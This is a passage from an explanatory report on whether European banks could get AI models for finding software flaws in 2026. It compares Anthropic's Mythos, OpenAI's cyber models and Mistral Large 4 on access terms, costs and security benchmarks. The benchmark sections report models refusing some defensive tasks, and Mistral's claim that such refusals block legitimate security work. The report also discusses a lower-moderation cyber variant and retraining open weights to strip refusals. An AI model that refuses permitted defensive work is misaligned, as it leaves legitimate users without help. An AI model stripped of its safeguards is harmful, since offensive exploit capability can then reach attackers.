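A few banks in Britain had Mythos by July, but they were mainly the British operations of American lenders, according to Harriet Rees, chief information officer of Starling Bank and the finance ministry's "AI champion" for financial services. Reuters interviewed her for Seers, in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*. The week before, the chief executive of one of Britain's largest banks had said that the big British lenders still had no date for access, almost three months after White's promise. Anthropic told Reuters that it had begun supplying Mythos 5 to organisations outside the United States, but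 did not name any. British banks may have been among those that got it in the autumn.

No Swiss bank is publicly known to have Mythos either. UBS declined to comment to S&P Global. Switzerland was among the countries in the June expansion, but the Swiss partners are unknown. Finma, the Swiss regulator, expressed concern about the "uncontrolled and immediate availability" of such models, with unknown flaws turning up in nearly all software at once and attackers exploiting them immediately. Bloomberg's *Finma Says Immediate Mythos Access Would Pose Systemic Bank Risk* presented its comments as a warning against giving banks the tool quickly, but Finma could have that concern and still want a few vetted banks to have Mythos.

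### Security firms and the products they sell

CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, which sell security products to large companies, had Mythos from the first day as launch partners. After the June expansion, Dragos, Tenable, Netskope, BeyondTrust, Rubrik and the British telecoms group BT announced that they had joined, according to SecurityWeek.

At first this helped banks only indirectly, by making the products they bought safer. On 21 August, Anthropic connected Mythos 5 to Claude Security, its code-scanning tool. Customers on the Claude Enterprise business plan choose a collection of their own code for Mythos to search. They get a list of flaws, each with a category, severity and confidence ratings, and a suggested fix that a person has to approve. They can't prompt Mythos directly or ask it for an exploit.

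Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says that the danger is much lower when users receive only specific outputs. The company was also working with security firms to build Mythos 5 into their products in the same way. It stated no country restrictions for Claude Security, so from August a European bank with an Enterprise plan could apparently have used Mythos to search its code.

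That covers much, but not all, of what banks wanted in the spring. A bank's security team often needs to know whether an attacker could use a flaw, and it usually finds out by attempting an exploit, which Claude Security does not allow with Mythos. The bank must also be willing to give an American company's service access to its code.

### OpenAI's offer

European banks had an American alternative as early as May. On 7 May, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work. Developers and security teams could already get the ordinary GPT-5.5 through a vetting programme, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

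Four days later, Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI would extend GPT-5.5-Cyber to European businesses, governments, cybersecurity authorities and EU bodies such as the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. The preview was for vetted cybersecurity teams. As a regulator, the Commission was interested in the offer because access would let it follow the model's deployment closely and deal with security concerns. Regnier said the talks with Anthropic had not reached the same stage.

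On 12 May OpenAI said it was giving its latest models, including GPT-5.5-Cyber, to BBVA, Deutsche Telekom, Telefónica and dozens of other European companies, according to Sandle's *OpenAI gives European companies access to its latest models to bolster resilience*. It is unclear whether every company got the Cyber version, but Bloomberg's article on Mistral, published a day later, named BBVA, a large Spanish bank, as having access to it.

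OpenAI similarly offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to nine British banks that spring, according to Kleinman's *UK banks blocked from cyber AI tool Mythos get offer from rival*. DIGIT lists Lloyds, Nationwide and HSBC among the banks with access, and says NatWest and Santander already had it under existing agreements.

How much this made up for the lack of Mythos depends on how good GPT-5.5-Cyber was. Kleinman reported that the AI Security Institute found the two models performed at a similar level on its tasks. Anthropic's representative replied that Mythos was in a higher tier and therefore called for more caution. Both companies had something to gain from their position, since OpenAI was winning customers whom Anthropic had kept waiting and Anthropic had to justify the delay.

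### The terms for Mythos 5.2

Since November, security teams have been able to apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which vets organisations that do legitimate security work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* mentions no limit by country, and its terms do not exclude a bank's own security team, but Anthropic has not published how many European applicants it has accepted.

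The price has fallen to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost. A search that uses 100 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens now costs $1,200, down from $3,750 in April, which is hardly an obstacle for a large bank.

Data retention may be a bigger concern. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos prompts and responses for 30 days to monitor for misuse. If a bank used Mythos to search its own software for vulnerabilities, that data would include pieces of its code and a list of the vulnerabilities found. Anthropic plans an alternative that keeps the data on the customer's infrastructure and runs automated checks there. Until that is ready, approved security customers that already have a zero-retention agreement can keep it.

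### How far banks were shut out in May and December

In mid-May, European banks largely lacked access to Mythos, and no euro-area bank is known to have had it. But BBVA had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber by the time Bloomberg reported Mistral's talks, so a European bank that wanted help finding flaws that month could try OpenAI as well as wait for Mistral.

As of December, banks can apply for direct use of Mythos 5.2, and those on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can have it scan their code without applying. "Largely denied" therefore no longer describes the published rules. It may still describe practice, because no euro-area or Swiss bank is publicly known to have direct access and the evidence for British banks stops in July. The gap that Mistral was reportedly discussing with banks in May had already narrowed by the time it released Large 4. Its remaining advantage over Anthropic had more to do with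 who could withdraw a bank's access and where the bank's code had to go than with whether the bank could get a model at all.

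## What Mistral released in October 2026

Mistral released Large 4 in two stages. On 6 October it opened a public preview that let customers' software send requests to the model on Mistral's servers through an application programming interface (API). On 29 October it published the model's weights.

Mistral monitored the preview and automatically blocked malicious requests, especially those about cyberattacks, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. Mistral also planned a second, private API for leading security firms and state authorities. It said in its announcement that these partners would get the same model with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". They were to red-team the model, which means deliberately attacking or misusing it to find its weaknesses.

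According to Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra*, Mistral had confirmed that it would release the weights on 27 October, although in its own announcement it promised them only by the end of the month. They appeared on 29 October on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

Mistral gave the downloadable model three more weeks of reinforcement learning than the preview version, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). Reinforcement learning is a kind of training that rewards a model for successful answers. Test scores from early October are therefore for an earlier version. Mistral also told Journal du Net that it planned a major update within two months, so a bank that takes half a year to approve new software could approve a model that Mistral had already replaced.

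### How the model works

Large 4 is a "mixture of experts", a language model that uses only some of its parameters to process each token, whereas an ordinary "dense" model uses all of them. Its designers split much of the network into 128 blocks, called experts, and the model selects four of them for each token. One further expert processes every token, according to News.at's *Mistral Large 4*, which drew on the technical description published with the weights. Training determines what each expert in this kind of model handles, and despite the name, developers don't normally set one aside for a subject such as banking or cybersecurity.

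Mistral announced that 49 billion of the model's trillion parameters are active at a time, but the later technical description lists 52 billion. The two figures, both about 5% of the total, may count different components, or Mistral may have corrected the first one. Four of the 128 experts would account for only about 30 billion active parameters, so roughly 20 billion more, including the shared expert, must be active for every token.

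A bank running Large 4 needs relatively little computation for the model's size, but a great deal of memory. Generating each token takes about as much computation as it would with a dense model of 50 billion parameters. The computer still has to keep all one trillion parameters in memory, because the next token may use different experts.

Mistral trained the model from scratch rather than building on another company's model. It still used American processors, running 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs in its own European data centres. Journal du Net rounds the number to 4,000 and says they are in France. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief science officer, told the outlet that most Chinese laboratories use two to three times as many.

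Mistral also trained the model specifically to find software flaws. Its staff built a system that generates hundreds of thousands of isolated environments in which the model practices mathematics, programming or finding vulnerabilities. Mensch described similar training to parliament in May. Anthropic, by contrast, says Mythos's security skills emerged from general improvements.

Mistral wrote that it had worked with large companies in finance and many other industries to train Large 4. It did not name the companies or say whether they had supplied data, tasks or advice. Some may be banks, but Mistral's statement also covers manufacturing, shipping and pharmaceuticals, and it does not link the finance companies to security work.

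### Three ways to use it

A bank could in principle use Large 4 through Mistral's service, download it, or become a partner and get the cyber variant. Its dependence on Mistral would be quite different in each case.

| | Mistral's service | Downloaded weights | Cyber variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Paying customers | Anyone with the hardware | Partners that Mistral selects and vets |
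| For what | General work, including defensive security, subject to Mistral's filters | Internal work and finished products, but not selling access to the model without a further licence | Penetration tests, vulnerability analysis and similar work on systems that the user owns or has explicit permission to test |
| Who can withdraw it | Mistral | Nobody, once the user has a copy | Mistral, presumably, under contracts it has not published |

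Mistral's customers can choose to have their requests processed in Europe or the United States, though limited transfers to subcontractors may take place outside the chosen region. In the October announcement, Mistral also promised a European deployment that it would run entirely by itself, independently of other digital suppliers and under European law. A bank worried about where its code goes would need to check which of these terms applied to its contract. Microsoft, Nvidia and the model marketplace OpenRouter also offer Large 4, according to Le Café du Geek's *Mistral Large 4 dévoile ses poids* (2026), but a bank that used one of them would add an American company to its supply chain.

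Customers of the service can also lose a model because Mistral routinely retires old ones. Mistral released its Large 2 model in July 2024 (Mistral, 2024) and retired it the following March. On 29 September 2026, Mistral announced in its public *Changelog* that it would retire one version of its document-reading model the next day. Customers could switch to a newer version at the same price, but a bank that had tested its procedures on the old version would have had to test them again.

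A bank that downloads the model's weights avoids this problem and can keep the same version for as long as it likes. The download does not include the filters that Mistral runs on its own servers, so the bank has to supply its own safeguards.

The licence is a modified version of the MIT licence, a short and very permissive one that programmers often use. Arab 48's *نموذج ذكاء اصطناعي أوروبي بتريليون معامل يدخل مرحلة الإتاحة المفتوحة* (2026) gives the fullest account of its terms. Users may run the model, change it, train it further and share their versions, as long as they keep the copyright notices. A company that wants to offer the model itself as a service must get a separate licence from Mistral. Organisations don't need one for internal use, or for a finished product that uses the model for particular functions.

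A bank could therefore search its own code without asking Mistral. The terms are less clear for smaller banks that share an IT company. That company might need the separate licence if it ran Large 4 and gave dozens of savings banks general access to it, but a tool that only returned a list of flaws would probably count as a finished product. This interpretation is based on the reported terms and would need checking against the exact wording. The licence also disclaims any warranty for the model and its output, so a bank that installed a faulty patch written by Large 4 would bear the loss.

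These terms are stricter than the Apache 2.0 licence that Mistral used for Large 3. They may also matter under EU law, because the AI Act exempts freely licensed models from some duties unless they pose "systemic risk". News.at found nothing in Mistral's documents about how Large 4 is classified.

Mistral offers selected partners a cyber variant that is more capable at advanced security work. Arab 48 reports that these partners must pass checks and accept contractual safeguards. Le Café du Geek notes that Mistral has not published a price or a date for wider availability.

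It is not clear how the variant differs from the ordinary model. Mistral may have trained it further on security tasks, removed some of its refusals, or both. The difference matters to a bank deciding whether to apply, because the licence allows the bank to retrain its own copy of the open weights. The bank could try to reduce refusals that way, but it would have much more trouble reproducing months of specialised training. It is also not clear whether the variant is the version that partners used through the private API earlier in October.

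The variant also shares many of the drawbacks Mistral criticises in closed models. In October the company argued that losing access to a model during a cyberattack could be a critical security risk. A partner that relies on the variant apparently runs the same risk unless its contract guarantees access, though the supplier would be European and the partner could fall back on the open weights.

### The Orange Cyberdefense agreement

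Orange Cyberdefense, the security arm of the French telecoms group Orange, is the only company publicly known to have signed up for the cyber variant. It provides managed security, monitoring and testing other organisations' systems for them, and had revenue of €1.3 billion in 2025. It is the first European managed security provider to join Mistral's Design Partner programme, according to ChannelNews' *Orange Cyberdefense s’allie à Mistral AI pour renforcer ses services de cybersécurité*.

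The company has chosen two initial uses. One is penetration testing and technical audits, where it wants the model to explore more ways of attacking a client's systems than its staff could try alone. The other is investigating break-ins, which involves working out from logs and other traces how the attackers got in and what they reached. Finding flaws in source code, the task that made Mythos famous, is at most part of the first use.

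Orange Cyberdefense promises to control who can use the model, keep records of what it does, test the model's own security and have people supervise it. Experts will remain responsible for every critical action, according to Boursorama's *Orange Cyberdefense annonce un partenariat avec Mistral sur la cybersécurité*. These precautions are sensible for a tool that attacks live systems, because a mistaken command could shut down a client's business. But the company has so far announced them only in a press release and has not published the procedures behind them.

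Orange Cyberdefense will run its security models on computing capacity in Europe and introduce them gradually, starting with selected services for companies and public bodies, according to CNA's *Orange unit signs deal to Mistral's latest AI cybersecurity model*. Its specialists will also send Mistral feedback to improve the model. Neither company has published terms on whether this feedback could include anything learned from a client bank's systems.

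The two companies have not disclosed financial terms either. Thomas points out in *Orange s’allie à Mistral* that the announcement gives no measured improvement in detection or speed, and that generating more attack scenarios helps only if someone can tell which ones are realistic. Orange Cyberdefense calls itself "agnostic" about suppliers and may work with other AI companies.

This agreement could give banks an indirect way to use the variant, much as Claude Security gave them indirect use of Mythos. A bank that already buys penetration tests from Orange Cyberdefense could benefit without a Mistral contract or new GPUs. Nobody has yet named a bank that uses the variant this way.

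### Running Large 4 on a bank's own computers

A bank that wants to keep both its code and the model in its own building needs enough GPU memory to hold all the model's parameters. A trillion parameters take up about 1,000 gigabytes when each is stored at 8 bits, and half as much at 4 bits. The lower precision can make the model slightly less accurate.

The model also needs working memory, mainly for intermediate results about the text it has read. Mistral's documentation for the older Large 2 provides a basis for estimating how much. That model's 123 billion parameters take up 246 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and Mistral recommended about 297 gigabytes of GPU memory, which is about a fifth more. Mistral's recommendation for 4-bit parameters implies nearly the same proportion.

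Nvidia's B200 has about 180 gigabytes of memory, so four of them have 720 and eight have 1,440. Adding a fifth to the size of Large 4 gives the following estimates:

| Bits per parameter | Parameters alone | With working memory | Four B200s | Eight B200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 GB | 2,400 GB | Too small | Too small |
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 1,200 GB | Too small | Fits, 240 GB spare |
| 4 | 500 GB | 600 GB | Fits, 120 GB spare | Fits, 840 GB spare |

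This agrees with Journal du Net's report that Mistral was preparing 8-bit and 4-bit versions for four to eight B200 or B300 GPUs. The B300 has about 50% more memory than the B200. News.at found that all the examples in the technical description use eight GPUs.

The allowance of a fifth may be too low for security work. Large 4 can take in a million tokens at once, up from about 128,000 for Large 2. Anthropic's researchers also ran hundreds of agents in parallel, and each agent needs its own working memory. A bank with four B200s could probably run a few agents on modest pieces of code, but a search on the scale of Anthropic's would need more hardware or much more time.

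LeMagIT reported in May that BNP Paribas had about forty of Nvidia's older H100 GPUs on its premises. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen have 1,280, just enough for the 8-bit version of Large 4 by the same estimate. The bank could therefore fit the model on hardware it already owned, but this would use about 40% of those GPUs, which are presumably needed for other work. BNP also has an option to use Mistral's computing capacity. Neither fact shows that the bank runs Large 4.

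### What it costs to read a bank's code

Most banks would probably try the hosted service first, since it requires no hardware. At the end of October, Mistral charged $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens, according to Le Café du Geek.

Suppose a bank has 10 million lines of code averaging ten tokens each. Reading all of it once takes 100 million input tokens and costs $70. If the model also writes 10 million tokens of notes and reports, that adds $21, for a total of $91. The same number of tokens would cost $1,200 with Mythos 5.2, about thirteen times as much.

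The price is somewhat uncertain. Mistral's changelog advertised a 50% discount for the first two weeks, but the prices Clubic reported on launch day were almost the same as those Le Café du Geek reported after the discount should have ended. If both outlets quoted the discounted price, the search would cost about $180.

A single pass is also unrealistic. The model would read many files that could not contain an interesting flaw, and it could miss flaws that span distant parts of the code, because it can take in only a hundredth of the 100 million tokens at once. In the earlier example of the negative bank transfer, the faulty routine and the overnight payment files that reach it might fall into different portions. An agent would have to follow the connection between them, run tests and reread the relevant code. Even twenty passes would cost about $1,800, which is little for a bank.

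These sums compare token prices, not the cost of finding a flaw. Large 4 could easily cost more than Mythos if it needed many more attempts to find the same bug or raised more false alarms for staff to check. The prices do suggest that few banks would run Large 4 on-premises to save money, since a server with eight B200s costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, enough to pay for thousands of single passes through the hosted service. The better reason to buy a server is to keep control of the code and the model.

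### Whether this is the product reported in May

The October release resembles the project Bloomberg described. Mistral promotes Large 4 for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and organisations can run it themselves. Lample told Journal du Net that customers had complained they couldn't use closed models for defence because they had little or no access to them. He said Mistral could help by giving them a model that they would own and could use without limits. Bloomberg's reporters expected Mistral to make a similar pitch to banks, though Lample didn't say that any of these customers were banks.

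Mistral's changelog also lists no other cybersecurity model between May and late October, so Large 4 is the obvious candidate if the project from May has been released publicly. However, the changelog might not include a product that Mistral supplied privately to a few banks.

Neither of the October models fully matches Bloomberg's description. Its sources described a model focused on cybersecurity, and one of them called it an off-the-shelf version of Mistral's earlier work for banks. Large 4 is available off the shelf, but it is a general-purpose model that Mistral also promotes for law, finance and satellite image analysis. The cyber variant has the right focus, but customers cannot simply buy it. Banker wrote in May that the model was designed specifically for European banks, which Large 4 clearly wasn't. Bloomberg's sources did not say this, so it counts more against Banker's version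 than against a link between Large 4 and the model Bloomberg described.

The model that banks heard about in May was probably not Large 4 in its present form. Clubic reports that Mistral trained Large 4 in two months, and the company was still refining it in October, so the main training probably began in the summer. In May, Mistral's newest model for programming and agents was Medium 3.5, released on 28 April. Mistral could have shown banks a security tool built on Medium 3.5 and later moved the tool to Large 4. It could also have had an early specialised model and used the lessons in training Large 4, or dropped the project. The first possibility seems the most plausible, since companies often replace the model inside a product, but there is no direct evidence for it.

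No bank has been publicly identified as using or testing Large 4 for security, or as a design partner for the cyber variant. KultureGeek's *Mistral Large 4 devient téléchargeable, avec une licence encadrant les hébergeurs* mentions banks only as an example of organisations with confidential data. It says that ENISA, Orange Cyberdefense, Cisco and CrowdStrike are working with Mistral on security uses, and that ENISA is trying Large 4 to find flaws, audit code and analyse security logs. ENISA's spokesman had confirmed in mid-October that the agency was testing how well Mistral's models could find, fix and exploit vulnerabilities, according to ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026).

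Cisco, CrowdStrike and ENISA already had Mythos. Their interest suggests that Mistral's models are worth testing even for organisations with an alternative, but it is weak evidence about demand from the banks that were still waiting for Anthropic to give them access.

No bank has been named as a user of the model, but that is only weak evidence that none uses it. Anyone can download Large 4 without announcing it, and banks rarely discuss their security tools. But if Mistral had signed a bank as a partner for the cyber variant, it would have had a strong commercial reason to publicise the deal, as Orange Cyberdefense did with its own.

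## What tests show about the models' cybersecurity ability

When Mistral announced Large 4 in October, it supported its security claims with scores on benchmarks, which are standard tasks used to compare models. Its main result was 82% on a test of finding and repairing bugs in open-source software, the highest score of any model. Two leading American models scored about zero because they refused to do the work. A bank would therefore want to know how much of Mistral's lead reflects skill, and whether Large 4 comes anywhere near Mythos.

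### The Cyber Index

Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent firm that compares AI models, launched its Cyber Index on 25 September. The index combines three tests of defensive work, and in all of them the model can read the program's source code, as a bank's own security staff could. The firm does not ask any model for a working exploit, so the index does not measure the ability to write one, which is what most worried Anthropic's researchers about Mythos.

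Mistral's 82% comes from the part called CyberGym-E2E-AA ("E2E" means "end to end"). It has 131 tasks, drawn from a larger collection of 920 known vulnerabilities. Each task uses a different open-source project written in C or C++, languages in which a small coding mistake can corrupt a program's memory. The model has to find such a mistake, produce an input that triggers it, and write a patch.

CWE-Bench-AA, from Collinear AI, has 120 tasks. In each, the model gets a real open-source project and a description of the area of concern, and must find the flaw and patch it without breaking legitimate behaviour. The tasks cover all ten categories of the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of security risks in web applications. Some categories, such as faulty access control, resemble mistakes a bank's own programmers might make.

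DeepsecBench-AA, from the web-hosting company Vercel, requires the model only to find flaws, not repair them. Ubl and Dodds (2026) described the original version in *DeepsecBench*. They chose 50 files from an open-source project as it stood just before its developers fixed many flaws, and listed 231 flaws that human reviewers had judged to be real. They keep the project's name secret so that nobody can train a model on the answers.

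Their score combines recall (R), the share of the 231 flaws that the model finds, with precision (P), the share of its reports that are real:

Score = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

The best model in July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found 71 of the 231 flaws, a recall of 30.7%, and 96.3% of its reports described real flaws, which gives a score of 35.6. The formula weights recall so heavily that false alarms barely lower the score. If half of the model's reports had been false, it would still have scored 33.3. Ubl and Dodds argue that a missed flaw stays unfixed, while a false alarm does not make the code less secure. A bank whose staff must check every report might well choose a formula that penalises false alarms more.

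Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* gives the results for the Large 4 preview and six other models. The figures are percentages, except for the index and the last column, which is the average of the two parts other than CyberGym-E2E-AA.

| Model | CyberGym-E2E-AA | CWE-Bench-AA | DeepsecBench-AA | Cyber Index | Average without CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
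| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 74 | 68 | 27 | 56 | 47.5 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | 79 | 63 | 26 | 56 | 44.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 78 | 57 | 24 | 53 | 40.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai) | 74 | 56 | 20 | 50 | 38 |
| Large 4 preview (Mistral) | 82 | 51 | 16 | 50 | 33.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), declined some tasks | 0 | 63 | 37 | 33 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), declined some tasks | 1 | 58 | 27 | 29 | 42.5 |

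The index is the unweighted average of its three parts. For Large 4, (82 + 51 + 16) / 3 is 49.7, which rounds to the published 50. The same calculation reproduces the other six totals.

Of the seven models, Large 4 came first on CyberGym-E2E-AA and last on the other two parts of the index. Its 82% on CyberGym-E2E-AA is about 107 of the 131 tasks, three or four more than MiMo-V2.6-Pro solved, and chance could easily produce a lead that small. It trailed MiMo by 12 points on CWE-Bench-AA and 10 on DeepsecBench-AA. If the index uses Vercel's formula, Large 4's DeepsecBench-AA score of 16 means it found roughly one in seven of the known flaws, while GPT-6 Astra's 37 means it found about a third.

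This lopsided result may come from Mistral's training in automatically generated environments, which suits memory errors because a program can check the answers. Or some of the bugs may have been in Large 4's training data, since CyberGym-E2E-AA is the only part of the index built on an openly available benchmark. The other two parts are private. There is no direct evidence that Mistral trained on the answers, and the other models could have been trained on them too. Still, a bank should probably give more weight to the private tests, because its own code is also private.

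### Skill and willingness

Mistral attributed the near-zero scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra to refusals. In its announcement, relayed in Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*, it argued that defending software often starts with proving that a bug exists, the kind of work that closed models' safety filters block.

For a bank with an ordinary account, zero is a fair score for Astra on this test, because a model that refuses finds nothing. But it is a very poor measure of Astra's ability. The index averages scores lowered by refusals with scores from tasks the models attempted, so Large 4 beats Astra by 50 to 33 overall even though Astra did better on both of the parts it mostly attempted. Astra would have matched Large 4's total by solving 49% of the CyberGym tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash, which did worse than Astra on the other two parts, solved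 74%. The top-five world ranking that Mistral claims for Large 4 on this index therefore depends on other models' refusals as well as on Large 4's skill.

Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) measures more clearly how much refusals lower a model's score. It counts refusals as failures. It also uses memory errors and similar crashes in open-source projects. In 60 tasks, the model gets the source code without a description of the bug and must produce a file that crashes the program. In another 56, it gets the file that causes the crash and a crash report, and must write a patch.

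Opus 5.5 scored 55% on CyberBench under ordinary conditions and 75% in an entry marked "CVP", presumably Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for vetted security teams. Both entries used the same model, so most of the difference probably comes from what it was allowed to do. The higher score was about level with those of two Chinese open-weight models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (75%) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (74%). For this type of bug, the leading models seem to differ more in which requests they refuse than in ability.

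Refusals can also change from one version to the next. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 78% on CyberBench, but GPT-6.1 Sol scored 39%, and its average time per task fell from about twelve minutes to under four. The shorter time makes it more likely that the newer version refused tasks than that it was worse at finding bugs. Refusals also depend on how the test is set up. Opus 5.5 attempted much of CyberBench but almost nothing in CyberGym-E2E-AA, which involves similar work. Vals AI lists no Mistral model, so it has no results on whether Large 4 refuses such tasks.

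### Security competitions

Mistral also reported that Large 4 solved 93% of Cybench, or about 37 of its 40 tasks. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) took these tasks from professional "capture the flag" (CTF) competitions, in which contestants break into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A model solves a task by submitting the right text. The benchmark's website separates tasks solved unaided from those solved with a series of intermediate questions, and measures difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve the task.

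Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview solved all 35 Cybench tasks it tried, on each of ten attempts, according to *Cybench*, a web page of notes on the company's system card. The full benchmark has 40 tasks, so the result is not strictly comparable with Large 4's. Cybench can also no longer distinguish between the best models, since Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 also scored 100% but did clearly worse than Mythos in harder tests. Large 4's score of 93% shows that it is competent at puzzles of this kind, but not how it compares with Mythos.

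The tasks are also old enough for solutions to have spread online. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) notes that many tests use bugs with public write-ups, so a high score can partly reflect a model repeating what it has read. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, cited in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), also warned that models were taking only months to master tests that researchers had expected to last for years.

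CTF Speedrun adds a time limit. According to Gerke's *Large 4*, Large 4 solved 18 of 19 tasks within 40 minutes, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came second with 16. These are Mistral's own figures, and the difference is only two tasks. Gerke also notes that Mistral compared its model with other open-weight models and avoided its American competitors. By October, Z.ai had newer models than GLM-5.2.

### Large 4 against Chinese open-weight models

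Arthur Mensch said in Abu Dhabi that Large 4 was "above the Chinese models on certain aspects, including cyber", according to a Reuters report quoted by Tom's Hardware. Large 4 did score above the Chinese models on CyberGym-E2E-AA and on Mistral's own CTF Speedrun. On the Cyber Index as a whole, it trailed MiMo-V2.6-Pro by six points and tied with GLM-5.3-Flash.

GLM-5.3-Flash is also much smaller than Large 4, with 320 billion parameters against roughly a trillion. By the same estimate used for Large 4, its 8-bit version needs about 384 gigabytes of GPU memory and would fit on three B200s, while Large 4 needs seven. MiMo is about as large as Large 4 but was far cheaper to run on Artificial Analysis's general intelligence test, at $0.13 per task against $1.13 for Large 4 at its full price. A bank that wanted the best open-weight model for its money would probably start with one of the Chinese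 models, if it were willing to accept a Chinese supplier.

All the Cyber Index scores above are for the preview. Tom's Hardware quotes a forecast from Artificial Analysis that Large 4 would rank among the top three open-weight models on the index once Mistral released the weights. Mistral trained the released version further, which could have improved its scores, but the forecast is not a test of that version.

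BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) gives a less flattering result. Its list, last updated on 25 November, includes "Mistral Large 4.0" as an open-weight model, so this is presumably the released version. Without source code or hints, each model attacks 100 private practice systems made up of websites and the interfaces programs use to exchange data. Each system has four stages, from the first break-in to the completed attack, and counts as solved only if the model proves all four. Models get a second try.

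Large 4 solved 3 of the 100 systems and ranked 19th of 20 configurations. Claude Opus 5 came first with 22, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 21, while MiMo-V2.6-Pro solved 12 and GLM-5.3 solved 8. Large 4 refused nothing, so refusals do not explain its result. BB Arena left 11 configurations out of the ranking because safety refusals had stopped them on more than 10 systems. Large 4 often started on a system but seldom finished it, so counting individual stages narrows the gap somewhat. It completed 80 of 400 stages, against 115 for GLM-5.3 and 178 for Opus 5.

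BB Arena is a small site that also offers its practice systems for training AI models, and other testers have not repeated its results. But its test is closer to a penetration test than anything in the Cyber Index, and penetration testing is one of the two jobs for which Orange Cyberdefense chose Mistral's cyber variant. The variant may well do better than the ordinary model, but neither company has published a score for it.

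The same list gives some idea of the cost per success. Large 4 used $104 worth of tokens, or about $35 for each system it solved, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash needed $1.59. A low token price saves little if most attempts fail. Journal du Net's *Code, finance, français, cybersécurité... On a testé Mistral Large 4* puts Large 4's full price at $1.36 per million input tokens and $4.18 per million output tokens, which supports the earlier example's higher estimate of about $180 for one pass through the bank's code.

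Journal du Net also hid security flaws in a piece of code and asked Large 4, GLM-5.3 and GPT-6 Luna to audit it. It concluded that Large 4 excelled in French writing and cybersecurity but lagged in coding and analysis. One piece of code is too little to outweigh the larger tests, but the result is consistent with Large 4 doing better when it can read the source code.

### Tests of Mythos

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the most detailed independent tests of Mythos. In April it gave Mythos Preview a set of capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks and two simulated attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

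One of the simulations, "The Last Ones", is an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking full control. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. With a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, Mythos finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos could not finish "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

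The institute retested in May with a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. By July, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had moved ahead of Mythos 5 in the same simulation, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. These results largely support Mensch's testimony to the French parliament that another American company could do what Mythos did. They do not support the claim about Mistral's own models, because AISI's published comparisons do not include any of them.

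Mythos had a clearer lead in writing exploits. In May the security firm Bugcrowd launched ExploitBench with Carnegie Mellon University and specialists in Chrome security. The benchmark uses 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and scores a model on how far it gets from a crash towards running code of its choice. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) reports that Mythos averaged 9.90 points out of 16 and reached the highest level on 21 flaws, while GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51 and reached it on two. Mythos received occasional human hints, so the result does not show what it could do alone. Bugcrowd's chief scientist also warned against assuming similar results for web applications.

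Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* similarly found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits, based on about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing. Tests by the security firm XBOW provide some independent evidence on finding flaws. XBOW had ten experts test the model and found that it missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when it could read the source code, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

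### The gap between Large 4 and Mythos

No published test has compared Mythos and a Mistral model on the same tasks under the same conditions, so the gap between them is unmeasured. ENISA has been testing both Mythos 5 and Mistral's models and could run such a comparison, but it has not published one.

Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym (LLM Stats, 2026) and Large 4 scored 82% on CyberGym-E2E-AA, but these are different tests, so the scores can't be compared directly. In the usual version of the original CyberGym, the model gets a description of a known flaw and has to produce an input that triggers it. In CyberGym-E2E-AA, the model must find the flaw without that description and also repair it. The original has also become too easy to be useful for ranking the best systems. TrendAI (2026), a security company, announced in August that its product, which combines seven AI models, had solved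 97% of the original test's 1,507 tasks.

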